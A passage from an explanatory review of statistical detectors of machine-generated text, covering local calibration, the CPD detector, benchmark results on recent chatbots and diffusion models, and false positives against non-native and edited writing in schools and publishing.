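Kempton and colleagues use "Simpson's paradox" loosely, for any loss of signal from averaging over unlike groups. In their real data, the overall order did not reverse. In three of the ten largest of their 50 groups of similar contexts, human tokens were more probable than GPT-5.4's. In one of these three, 87% of the tokens came from GPT-5.4, and tokens from both sources were improbable, with average log-likelihoods near −3.8. A passage with many such contexts will get a human-like score from a likelihood detector, even though the contexts are typical of GPT-5.4.

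### Local calibration

To correct the problem, Kempton and colleagues judge each token against what is normal in its context:

1. OPT-125M reads a set of labelled human and machine texts. At each position, the program reduces the model's internal representation of the preceding text to 25 numbers and adds the probabilities of the five likeliest next tokens.
2. A small neural network learns from the human texts to predict a bell curve for the token's score, such as its log-likelihood, from these 30 numbers. A second network learns the same from the machine texts.
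3. For each token of a suspicious text, the program calculates how well each of the two curves predicts the actual score, and takes the logarithm of the ratio.
4. It adds up these logarithms over the whole text.

With $g_i$ for the token's score, $z_i$ for the 30 numbers, and $f_M$ and $f_H$ for the machine and human curves, the result is

$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{f_M(g_i\mid z_i)}{f_H(g_i\mid z_i)}$$

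Kempton and colleagues put the human curve on top. In the version above, a high value suggests a machine.

The same token probability can be evidence of a machine at one position and of a person at another. In the example with two kinds of position, suppose every curve has a standard deviation of 2 and a token has a log-likelihood of −3, or a probability of about 0.05. At an open position, this is closer to the machine average of −3.8 than to the human average of −4.2, so the token contributes +0.10, which is evidence of a machine. At a predictable position, it is closer to the human average of −1.6 than to the machine average of −1.2, so the token contributes −0.16, which is evidence of a person.

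#### Results

The table gives AUROCs before and after calibration. The Fast-DetectGPT row uses a simplified version that averages entropy minus surprise over tokens without dividing by the standard deviation.

| Statistic | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 0.56 → 0.92 | 0.51 → 0.89 | 0.63 → 0.94 |
| Log-rank | 0.54 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.78 | 0.61 → 0.87 |
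| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.63 → 0.85 | 0.73 → 0.81 | 0.80 → 0.87 |
| DMAP | 0.69 → 0.94 | 0.78 → 0.94 | 0.81 → 0.96 |

Calibration also improved every statistic on the peer reviews, but it did not always help on text from older models. On GPT-3.5 text, it lowered the simplified Fast-DetectGPT's score from 0.97 to 0.95.

At a 1% false-positive rate, log-likelihood identified 6% of GPT-5.4's texts before calibration and 33% after. The calibrated DMAP detector identified 55%. That rose to 81% when Kempton and colleagues used a larger network, a finer histogram, longer training and whole texts instead of 200 tokens.

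The table's comparison is not quite fair for log-likelihood, log-rank and Fast-DetectGPT, because only their calibrated versions were trained on labelled examples. The DMAP row is a better test because the uncalibrated DMAP detector also uses labelled texts. It compares each token's place in the distribution with one average histogram for people and one for the machine. Making the histograms depend on context raised its AUROC on GPT-5.4 from 0.69 to 0.94, so context must matter.

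DALD also recovers the signal, without separating contexts. It fine-tunes the surrogate model but still combines token scores in the usual way. With the same training texts, it reached AUROCs of 0.89, 0.96 and 0.94 on the three chatbots.

#### What calibration requires

A user needs labelled text from each model the detector should recognise. Kempton and colleagues put the training set at about 2,000 texts from each source, though one passage of their paper gives 500. On mixed text from all three chatbots, calibrated DMAP had an AUROC of 0.90 and a recall of 23% at a 1% false-positive rate. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC was much lower, at 0.74, but DALD did better than both, with an AUROC of 0.92 and a recall of 46%.

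The calibrator also works less well on unfamiliar kinds of writing. Kempton and colleagues trained it on seven of the eight kinds in RAID and tested it on the eighth, repeating this for each kind. For GPT-5.4 text, calibrated log-likelihood averaged an AUROC of 0.96 on familiar kinds and 0.84 on unfamiliar ones, with large differences between kinds. That is still far above the 0.56 without calibration. All the texts were in English.

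### CPD: comparing long and short contexts

*Context perturbation discrepancy* (CPD), the detector that *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* introduced in November 2026, needs no labelled text except to set a threshold. It measures how much the earlier text helps to predict each token:

1. Falcon-7B gives each token a probability based on all the text before it.
2. The same model gives the token a second probability based only on the one token immediately before it.
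3. The difference between the two log-probabilities is the gain from the earlier context.
4. The program subtracts the expected gain, which is the average over all possible next tokens, weighted by their full-context probabilities.
5. It adds up the results and divides by the standard deviation that the sum would have if the tokens were draws from the model. A high score suggests a machine.

With $p_j$ for the full-context distribution at position $j$ and $q_j$ for the one-token distribution,

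$$\text{CPD}(x)=\frac{\sum_j\Big[\log\dfrac{p_j(x_j)}{q_j(x_j)}-\mathrm{KL}(p_j\,\|\,q_j)\Big]}{\sqrt{\sum_j\mathrm{Var}_{v\sim p_j}\Big[\log\dfrac{p_j(v)}{q_j(v)}\Big]}}$$

The expected gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. The software adds a small constant under the square root to avoid division by zero.

#### A worked example

In this example with invented probabilities, a story about a bird reserve continues "She opened the door and saw a", and only three words can follow.

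| Next word | Full context | Only "a" | Gain | Gain minus expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heron | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.61 | 1.02 |
| man | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.59 |
| lot | 0.2 | 0.6 | −1.10 | −1.68 |

The expected gain, averaged over the candidate words, is 0.59. The full context doesn't change the likelihood of "man", so the word falls short of that average and counts as evidence of a human writer. "Heron" counts as evidence of a machine because the story makes it much more likely than the word "a" alone does.

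CPD's numerator is the sum of two parts. One is Fast-DetectGPT's numerator, which measures whether a token is more probable in its full context than expected. The other measures whether the token is less predictable from the preceding token alone than expected. Machine text should score high on the sum.

#### Results on three benchmarks

The researchers tested CPD on unedited English text from three collections:

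- GEN has text from eight open models in the Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, GPT-OSS and Llama 3 families.
- DetectRL-X has text from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Max.
- HART has text from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two open models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.3 70B.

Log-likelihood under Falcon-7B had AUROCs of 0.43 on GEN, 0.56 on DetectRL-X and 0.76 on HART. CPD had AUROCs of 0.94, 0.92 and 0.98, an average of 0.948. The next-best detector, the temperature-sensitivity method of Ma and colleagues, averaged 0.78, and Fast-DetectGPT averaged 0.69. At a 5% false-positive rate, CPD caught 80% of the machine texts on average, while Fast-DetectGPT caught 42%. These figures do not cover CPD's performance at the stricter 1% limit.

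The next table separates the sources of CPD's advantage.

| Score | GEN | DetectRL-X | HART |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPD without subtracting the expected gain | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Full-context part alone | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| One-token part alone | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| CPD | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Subtracting the expected gain is essential. Dividing by the standard deviation matters much less, since replacing it with the square root of the number of tokens changed the AUROC by less than 0.001.

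The full-context and one-token parts complement each other. On GEN, nearly all the signal comes from the one-token part, and the full-context part points slightly in the wrong direction. On HART, the full-context part is stronger. On DetectRL-X, each part is mediocre alone, but they work well together because combining them cancels some of the variation between texts by the same kind of writer.

When the researchers replaced the prediction based on only the preceding token with a single list of token probabilities, the same at every position, the combined score still had AUROCs of 0.93, 0.90 and 0.98. Much of the signal therefore seems to come from words that are uncommon in general but fit the text so far. Ghostbuster could learn a similar feature, but only from labelled examples.

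#### Differences between generating models

The average on GEN combines AUROCs that differ widely between models. The table lists them by model. Log-likelihood and CPD used Falcon-7B to score the texts, and Fast-DetectGPT used both Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version.

| Generating model | Log-likelihood | Fast-DetectGPT | CPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.97 |
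| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.78 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.97 |

Reversing log-likelihood's verdicts would raise its AUROC on GPT-OSS-20B to 0.97 but lower it on GPT-OSS-120B to 0.22, so neither direction suits both models.

Log-likelihood detected the larger model's text better than the smaller model's in all four families. The two GPT-OSS models were released together, so the difference between them cannot be due to progress over time. These results are evidence against the simple explanation that more capable models are always harder to detect, though reduced overconfidence could still be one of several causes.

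CPD, too, did worst on texts from GPT-OSS-20B. At a 5% false-positive rate, it caught 37% of them, while the temperature-sensitivity detector caught 60%. CPD caught at least 82% of the texts from each of the other seven models.

#### Length, scoring model and language

CPD is much less accurate on short texts. The researchers cut the same documents to 64, 128 and 256 tokens and averaged the results over the three collections. AUROC rose from 0.81 at 64 tokens to 0.90 at 128 and 0.95 at 256, while recall at a 5% false-positive rate rose from 40% to 63% and 80%. A single paragraph may therefore be too short to classify confidently.

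CPD's performance also depends on the scoring model. On GEN, its AUROC was 0.94 with Falcon-7B, 0.92 with GPT-Neo-2.7B or Llama 2 7B, 0.87 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 with Falcon-7B-Instruct. Log-likelihood scored between 0.37 and 0.54, so none of the five models raised it much above chance (0.5). Sandhan, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust LLM Detectors?*, also found that training-free detectors depend heavily on the scoring model.

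On the DetectRL-X texts in other languages, CPD's AUROC with Falcon-7B was lowest in Arabic (0.65) and Russian (0.68) and highest in French (0.94). TempTest did slightly better than CPD in Russian and Portuguese.

### What the average discards

Two texts can have the same average log-likelihood even though their probable and improbable tokens occur in different places. Calibration and CPD both recover some of that difference, which shows that text from the models they covered still differs statistically from human text, even where the log-likelihood AUROC is near 0.5.

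Besides token probabilities, local calibration uses labelled examples and the scoring model's internal representation of the context, while CPD uses a second set of predictions. But both start from a small open model, and CPD takes about 0.18 seconds per text on one graphics card, compared with 0.11 for log-likelihood. Log-likelihood is therefore limited partly by how it combines the evidence, rather than by a lack of access to the generating model.

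It is unclear which of the two methods is better, because Kempton and colleagues used OPT-125M and chatbots from 2026, while the CPD tests used Falcon-7B and older chatbots. Calibration could also improve CPD, since CPD averages over contexts that may behave differently.

### Chinese text from newer models

Log-likelihood has done better on some text from models newer than GPT-5.4. In *C-HAT-Bench*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested ten zero-shot detectors on Chinese news, legal documents, answers, encyclopedia entries and literature. The machine texts came from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Plus. The table gives AUROCs for all six models together. The models continued the first 30 tokens of a human text in the first column and wrote from a prompt in the others.

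| Detector | Continuation | Topic only | Detailed outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Binoculars | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| SpecDetect | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

Log-likelihood scored 0.74 on the Chinese texts, well above its 0.56 on GPT-5.4's English texts. The Chinese texts were longer, averaging over 1,100 characters, and the two tests also differed in language, subjects and scoring set-up. The gap therefore doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 is easier to detect than GPT-5.4, especially since the 0.74 is an average over six models.

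The detailed outline lowered every detector's score. It gave the model facts, names and an order taken from the human text, which probably steered it away from its most predictable wording. A test that asks a chatbot only for "an article about" some topic may therefore overstate how well a detector works on text from users who write careful prompts.

SpecDetect, which measures the spread of token scores, did much better than log-likelihood. Its score depends on length, but the topic-only texts were about as long on average as the human ones, so average length cannot explain the result. This is further evidence that other summaries of the same probabilities can reveal a difference that the average does not show.

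### Text from diffusion models

Nearly all the text in detection research comes from models that write one token after another. A diffusion language model instead starts with a row of masked positions, predicts all the missing tokens at once, and keeps the most probable ones. It masks the others again and repeats until the text is complete. Because it uses the words on both sides of each gap, its text is not a sample from the left-to-right probabilities that most detectors use, though a detector can still score the finished text with a left-to-right model.

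*Can You Detect the Difference?* (Tarım and Onan, 2025) compares LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, with LLaMA 7B, which writes from left to right. Each model rephrased 500 abstracts of scientific papers and wrote 500 new ones from the papers' titles. Both models ran at temperature zero. The table gives average perplexities under GPT-2.

| Task | Human abstracts | LLaMA 7B | LLaDA 8B |
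|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | 43.0 | 18.4 | 44.6 |
| Writing from a title | 43.0 | 25.3 | 17.3 |

Tarım and Onan conclude that LLaDA's text can evade detectors that rely on perplexity. Its rephrased abstracts support this, but its new abstracts do not, because their perplexity was far below the human level and below LLaMA's. If perplexities were normally distributed with the averages and spreads in the study, a perplexity detector would have an AUROC of about 0.47 on the rephrased abstracts and 0.92 on the new ones.

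LLaDA's rephrased abstracts shared more wording with the originals than LLaMA's did. LLaDA's perplexity may therefore have been human-like because it kept much of the human text, rather than because diffusion produces human-like prose.

Tarım and Onan also call the new abstracts "doubly stealthy" because of their burstiness, measured here as variation in sentence length. But LLaDA's abstracts were less human-like than LLaMA's on this measure, scoring 0.18 against 0.31 for LLaMA and 0.33 for people. The study did not run any detectors, and a temperature of zero probably made the new abstracts more predictable than in ordinary use.

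### Models that remain untested

None of these studies tested OpenAI's GPT-6 models, Google's Gemini 4, or Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. The newest models in the English results for local calibration are GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and CPD has no results on any chatbot from 2026. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash appear only in the Chinese benchmark. The evidence on diffusion models comes from a single 8-billion-parameter model from 2025.

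The two GPT-OSS models show why results on one model cannot be assumed to hold for an untested one. Even for a new model from a familiar developer, a user would first need to collect sample texts from it and check whether they score higher or lower than human writing.

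## Why human and edited texts are misclassified

A likelihood detector wrongly flags a human text when the scoring model assigns it about the same probability as machine writing. This can happen because the text is formulaic, its vocabulary is simple, or the scoring model memorised it in training.

### Formulaic prose and simple words

Cover letters, contracts and lab reports reuse set phrases. After "Please do not hesitate to", a model gives "contact" a probability near 1, whether a person or a machine wrote the text. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars partly correct for this because they compare the observed surprise with the expected surprise, which is also low at such positions.

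Scores that compare a text's surprise with the model's expected surprise correct less well for simple vocabulary. Where many words could follow, the expected surprise averages over common words and many rare ones, so a writer who keeps choosing common words produces text with lower surprise than expected. Suppose a learner of English doesn't know the word "heron" and writes "She opened the door and saw a bird". If the model gives "bird" a probability of 0.1 and "heron" 0.02, the surprise of the last word falls from 3.91 to 2.30, while the expected surprise stays the same.

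Mistakes, by contrast, raise perplexity. If a learner writes "She open the door" and the model assigns "open" a probability of 0.002, that token has a surprise of 6.2. A learner's essay can therefore have a lower or higher perplexity than a native speaker's, depending on how plain its words are and how many mistakes it contains.

The problem may extend to trained classifiers. In *Exploring the Limitations of Detecting Machine-Generated Text*, Doughman, Afzal and colleagues found classifiers highly sensitive to a text's style and complexity. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) argues that trained detectors largely measure how typical a text is, as likelihood scores do. It also derives an impossibility result similar to known fairness theorems, except that the property that should not affect the verdict is typicality, which the detector itself relies on, rather than something like a person's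 race.

### Memorised passages

Unlike formulaic prose, which anyone who knows the genre can predict, a memorised passage is predictable only to a model that saw it in training. The table shows the scores of six of the 11 famous texts that Hans and colleagues tested with Binoculars, which classifies texts scoring below 0.901 as machine-written.

| Text | Log-perplexity | Log cross-perplexity | Score |
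|---|---|---|---|
| US Constitution | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| "I have a dream" speech | 1.00 | 1.23 | 0.81 |
| Passage from *Cosmos* | 2.39 | 2.83 | 0.85 |
| "Blowin' in the Wind" | 1.12 | 1.22 | 0.92 |
| *A Tale of Two Cities*, first chapter | 2.72 | 2.75 | 0.99 |
| "To Fall in Love with You" | 3.30 | 3.27 | 1.01 |

The Constitution has a perplexity of only about 2. Its cross-perplexity is also low, but not low enough to bring the ratio back to 1. If a model gives the next token of a memorised sentence a probability of 0.95 and one alternative 0.05, the expected surprise is 0.20, because it includes the alternative. The real text always continues with the memorised token, whose surprise is only 0.05.

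A passage's fame alone doesn't predict whether it will be misclassified. The opening of *A Tale of Two Cities* scored like ordinary human prose, while the *Cosmos* passage scored as machine-written, with a log-perplexity that suggests little memorisation.

Hans and colleagues argue that flagging memorised text is consistent with what the detector measures, since a language model could well produce the Constitution. They consider this acceptable in a plagiarism check but undesirable when someone is removing machine text from training data. A long quotation from a famous document can also make the whole essay containing it score as more machine-like.

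### The 2023 test of essays by non-native writers

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven widely used detectors on two sets of human-written essays. One set had 91 essays from a Chinese educational forum, written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The other had 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors labelled 61.2% of the TOEFL essays machine-written, compared with 5.2% of the American ones.

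Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one of the seven detectors, and 18 were flagged by all seven. Those 18 had significantly lower perplexity than the rest, so Liang and colleagues suspected that limited vocabulary was the cause.

They tested this by having ChatGPT change the essays' word choices. When it made the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, the average false-positive rate fell to 11.8%. When it simplified the American essays, the rate rose to 56.7%. The second result is weaker evidence because the detectors may have responded to ChatGPT's wording in general rather than to the simpler vocabulary. That can't explain the first result, because the detectors flagged the TOEFL essays less often after ChatGPT rewrote them.

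Liang and colleagues also measured the perplexity of abstracts from 1,574 papers accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2023, whose deadlines fell before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors based in countries where English is not the native language had lower perplexity, even after controlling for review ratings. The difference was only modestly significant (p = 0.033), and an author's country is a rough guide to their first language.

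A larger weakness of the main comparison is that the two sets of essays differ in the writers' ages, the task and the source as well as in native language, so the gap between 61% and 5% can't be attributed to language alone. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their samples were small and that most of the detectors relied on GPT-2. They did not test DetectGPT but suggest that methods like it might be fairer.

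### Later tests of bias

Hans and colleagues tested Binoculars on essays from EssayForum, a website where learners of English get help with academic writing. It correctly classified 99.67% of them, both before and after their grammar was corrected. The low error rate is good evidence that Binoculars does not flag learners' essays in large numbers. The comparison with the corrected versions is less informative, because correcting grammar leaves most of a writer's vocabulary unchanged, and vocabulary was the suspected cause of misclassification.

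Kempton and colleagues compared TempTest with Fast-DetectGPT on TOEFL essays. For the machine texts, they had GPT-4 rewrite the same essays to sound like a non-native speaker. With GPT-Neo-2.7B as the scoring model and thresholds set on Reddit stories, TempTest made fewer errors overall and flagged fewer human essays as machine-written. They call the result preliminary because few essays were available.

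In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) found that Czech texts by non-native speakers did not have lower perplexity than those by native speakers, so the supposed cause of misclassification seems to be absent in Czech. One possible reason is that Czech words have many endings, which gives learners more chances to make the mistakes that raise perplexity. Al Ali and colleagues also tested detectors from three families and found no systematic bias against non-native speakers. They conclude that contemporary detectors work without relying on perplexity, which conflicts with the claim in *Amplifying, Not Learning* that classifiers mostly measure typicality.

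#### A test on 41,743 student essays

The largest of these tests covers only American students. In *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025) ran 16 detectors on 41,743 persuasive essays from grades 6 to 12, including 10,664 by English-language learners. They tested whether the results differed by gender, race, economic status and English-learner status. Only 12 of the 64 combinations of detector and attribute showed an effect that was statistically significant and large enough for them to consider meaningful.

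The most consistent pattern was for learner status: most detectors rated learners' essays as more machine-like, but usually by a small margin. In the table, the learner gap is the difference in average score between learners and other students, and a positive number means that learners' essays looked more machine-like. The false-positive rates are calculated from the precision and recall that Stowe and colleagues report on a balanced set of human and machine essays.

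| Detector | False-positive rate | Learner gap |
|---|---|---|
| Desklib (trained) | 2% | 0.001 |
| Glimpse | 10% | 0.047 |
| Binoculars | 12% | 0.010 |
| DeTeCtive, MAGE version (trained) | 14% | 0.180 |
| Fast-DetectGPT, GPT-Neo | 21% | 0.019 |
| Fast-DetectGPT, Falcon-7B | 31% | −0.003 |
| Ghostbuster | 34% | 0.143 |

A detector can treat groups alike and still be too inaccurate to use. With Falcon-7B, Fast-DetectGPT showed almost no gap between language learners and other writers, but it flagged nearly a third of the human essays. Stowe and colleagues had set each threshold so that flagging human essays and missing machine-written ones were about equally common errors. A stricter threshold would flag fewer essays of both kinds.

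Their regression is a poor test of the 2023 explanation because it controls for perplexity. If detectors flag learners because their essays have low perplexity, this control removes the effect being tested. The learner gaps in the table are simple differences without that control, and they are still small for Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT.

Averages over broad groups also hid some differences. Seven detectors flagged essays by non-White learners significantly more often than other essays, while only one did so for White learners. Part of this contrast may arise because effects are harder to detect in smaller samples, and there were only 1,221 essays by White learners, compared with 9,443 by non-White learners. Most detectors rated essays by Asian and Pacific Islander students as more machine-like and essays by Black students as less machine-like. Fast-DetectGPT more often flagged essays by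 students who were not economically disadvantaged.

*Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), which studies detection in Russian, suggests that researchers may mistake the effect of writing conditions for the effect of the group a writer belongs to. If tightly regulated tasks make text look machine-like, a group that mostly writes under such conditions will be falsely flagged more often. TOEFL essays are a plausible case, because candidates answer a set question within a time limit. Testing this would require native speakers to write under the same conditions.

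Other groups have received less attention. *BAID* (2025) collects texts for testing detectors on African American Vernacular English, Singaporean English and writers of different ages, among other categories.

### Why a threshold does not carry over

*Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* measured how much a detector's false-positive rate changes when a user applies its threshold to new texts. The researchers set each detector's threshold on 2,000 human and 2,000 machine texts from the GEN collection, allowing at most 5% false positives, then used the same threshold on three test sets. The machine texts come from the same models as in the CPD tests, including GPT-OSS-120B for GEN and GPT-4o for DetectRL-X and HART. The table gives the false-positive rate followed by recall.

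| Detector | GEN | DetectRL-X | HART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 5% / 10% | 4% / 7% | 6% / 23% |
| TempTest | 5% / 20% | 23% / 54% | 10% / 80% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 4% / 25% | 25% / 49% | 4% / 83% |
| Binoculars | 4% / 23% | 30% / 57% | 7% / 86% |
| CPD | 4% / 78% | 7% / 70% | 4% / 92% |

Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars flagged five to six times as many human texts in DetectRL-X as intended. The log-likelihood threshold flagged few texts of either kind, less than 5% of the human texts and only 7% of the machine texts.

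A modest shift in human scores can cause such errors. If the scores follow a bell curve, a threshold 1.645 standard deviations above their average flags 5% of human texts. If the average on a new collection of human texts is one standard deviation higher, the same threshold flags 26%.

CPD was more reliable in English, partly because it divides its score by the expected standard deviation. Dividing by the number of tokens instead would have raised its false-positive rate on DetectRL-X from 7% to 12%. The English threshold was less reliable in other languages. CPD flagged 11.8% of human texts in Spanish, 11.3% in Arabic and 10.7% in German, but 4.6% in Chinese. Its AUROC in Spanish was 0.89, the highest of the eight detectors tested, but AUROC does not measure how well a particular threshold works.

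Changing the scoring model can also shift the scores. Replacing Falcon-7B with its instruction-tuned version raised the average CPD score of human texts in GEN from 0.06 to 1.49, but that of machine texts only from 4.57 to 4.62. The average human score therefore moved much closer to 2.06, the threshold for Falcon-7B.

*Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* recommends checking the threshold on human writing from the setting where people will use the detector. A school could do this with essays from before ChatGPT, but it would need many. If the detector flags none of 200 old essays, its actual false-positive rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

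### How many flags are correct

Someone who receives a flagged text needs to know what share of flagged texts really are machine-written. This depends on the false-positive rate and recall, and also on how common machine text is. If $\pi$ is the share of all texts that are machine-written, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-positive rate, then

$$\text{share of flags that are correct}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

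Suppose 100 of 1,000 essays are machine-written. A detector with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate flags 80 of these and 45 of the 900 human essays, so 64% of the essays it flags are machine-written. The table compares this example with the rates from DetectRL-X, where the detectors used thresholds from GEN.

| Detector | Machine texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
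| 80% recall, 5% false positives | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| CPD | 70 | 63 | 53% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 49 | 224 | 18% |
| Binoculars | 57 | 272 | 17% |

Before running Binoculars, a teacher would give any essay a 10% chance of being machine-written. A flag raises this only to 17%.

The proportion of flagged essays that are machine-written depends heavily on how common machine-written essays are, which is usually unknown. If a detector flags 80% of machine-written essays and 5% of human ones, 94% of its flags are correct when half the essays are machine-written, but only 14% are correct when one in a hundred is.

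In the 2023 test, all seven detectors wrongly flagged the same 18 of the 91 TOEFL essays. If their errors had been independent, they would have agreed on about 3 at most. Detectors that respond to the same property of a text tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent detectors would be. For the same reason, detectors may falsely flag one essay after another by a student with a plain style.

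### Edited and mixed-authorship text

Many texts have more than one author. A person may write a draft and have a chatbot polish it, or reword a chatbot's draft. HART contains both kinds. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* tested whether detectors could identify whether a person or a chatbot wrote the first draft. The table gives AUROCs for detecting machine-drafted text.

| Texts compared | Log-likelihood | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars | CPD |
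|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human draft and machine draft, both unedited | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| AI-edited human draft and unedited machine draft | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Unedited human draft and reworded machine draft | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| AI-edited human draft and reworded machine draft | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.77 |

In the last row, log-likelihood rated the AI-edited human draft as more machine-like than the reworded machine draft about three times out of four. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars also ranked the two wrongly slightly more often than not. A writer who had a chatbot polish their own work could therefore look more suspicious than someone who submitted a reworded machine draft.

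These detectors respond mainly to the final wording. When the researchers grouped the same texts by HART's labels for final expression, which treat AI-edited drafts as machine text and reworded machine drafts as human text, the AUROC was 0.74 for log-likelihood and 0.77 for Binoculars. CPD follows the draft's origin more closely, with an AUROC of 0.89 for origin and 0.66 for expression. The "human" label is loose, though, because people reworded only 101 of the drafts in a subset of 860, and models or automatic tools reworded the rest.

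Heavier editing by a model also makes misclassification more likely. Three models, including GPT-OSS-120B, edited 936 human drafts from GEN to different degrees, and the researchers compared the results with unedited machine texts. CPD's AUROC fell from 0.94 for the original drafts to 0.78 for the most heavily edited ones, and Fast-DetectGPT's fell from 0.47 to 0.25. Keeping false positives at 5% required a higher threshold for edited drafts, which lowered CPD's recall from 79% to 52%. A user who kept the threshold set for unedited drafts would instead flag more of the edited ones.

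This seems to contradict the 2023 result, in which ChatGPT's edits made TOEFL essays look more human. The instructions given to ChatGPT probably explain much of the difference, because Liang and colleagues asked for richer word choices, while ordinary polishing tends to replace unusual wording with common phrases. The TOEFL essays also started with unusually low perplexity. Light correction may have little effect in either direction, as it did on the EssayForum essays.

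Paraphrasing machine text can also raise its perplexity, so detectors miss some machine drafts that someone has reworded. Loosening the threshold to catch them would flag more human writing.

When a person and a chatbot both contribute to a text, a better score cannot determine whether that use of the chatbot was allowed, because rules differ. A school may allow a chatbot to correct grammar but not to write an essay, while a magazine may forbid both. A detector that scores the final wording suits neither rule well, because it may flag a student who used a chatbot only to correct grammar and pass a machine draft that a writer reworded for the magazine.

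### The dispute over use in schools and publishing

Editors as well as teachers now face this problem. *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (Johnston, 2026), published in October by the American broadcaster NPR, reported that editors were turning to imperfect detectors to screen out machine-written submissions. Writers who say the tools falsely accused them wonder what triggered the result. Some worry that they could lose their reputation or work before they can show that the (false) result was wrong.

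Much of the criticism of detectors concerns old or weak tools. The 2023 test used detectors built mostly on GPT-2, and later tests found smaller differences between groups or none. Among the 16 detectors Stowe and colleagues studied, the more accurate ones tended to show less bias (correlation −0.49). The best commercial classifiers also make far fewer errors than the likelihood detectors in the table of flags. If a tenth of the texts were machine-written, a classifier with 99% recall and a 0.5% false-positive rate would be correct in 96% of its flags. Those rates are slightly worse than Pangram's in the 2025 comparison.

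This defence applies to particular classifiers and does not support a perplexity threshold taken from another setting. Even at those rates, about one in 23 flagged texts would be the work of an honest writer. Liang and colleagues strongly caution against using detectors in education, especially on work by non-native speakers. Hans and colleagues see uses for detection in moderating online platforms and filtering training data, but warn that detectors are not worth using everywhere just because they exist.

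Much of the disagreement is about what happens after a detector flags a text. An editor who reads a flagged story more closely may waste some time, while a school that treats the flag as proof may punish an innocent student. An editor who rejects every flagged story unread also harms honest writers, who may never learn why. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* says that judgements about authorship or misconduct need human review and evidence independent of the detector. Earlier drafts or a conversation about the work could provide that evidence.

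Human reviewers also misclassify texts. Stowe and colleagues asked three expert annotators to tell student essays from continuations by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the annotators' accuracy was between 45% and 53%, about the same as guessing. But *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites a 2025 study by Russell and colleagues in which five people who used language models daily made one error on 300 non-fiction articles. The readers' experience and the length of the texts may both have contributed to the difference.

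A reviewer who has already seen the detector's verdict may not judge the text independently. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites a 2024 experiment by Zhu and colleagues in which labelling a passage as AI-written affected readers' judgements more than the text itself did. An editor or teacher can reduce this bias by having someone read the text before seeing its score.
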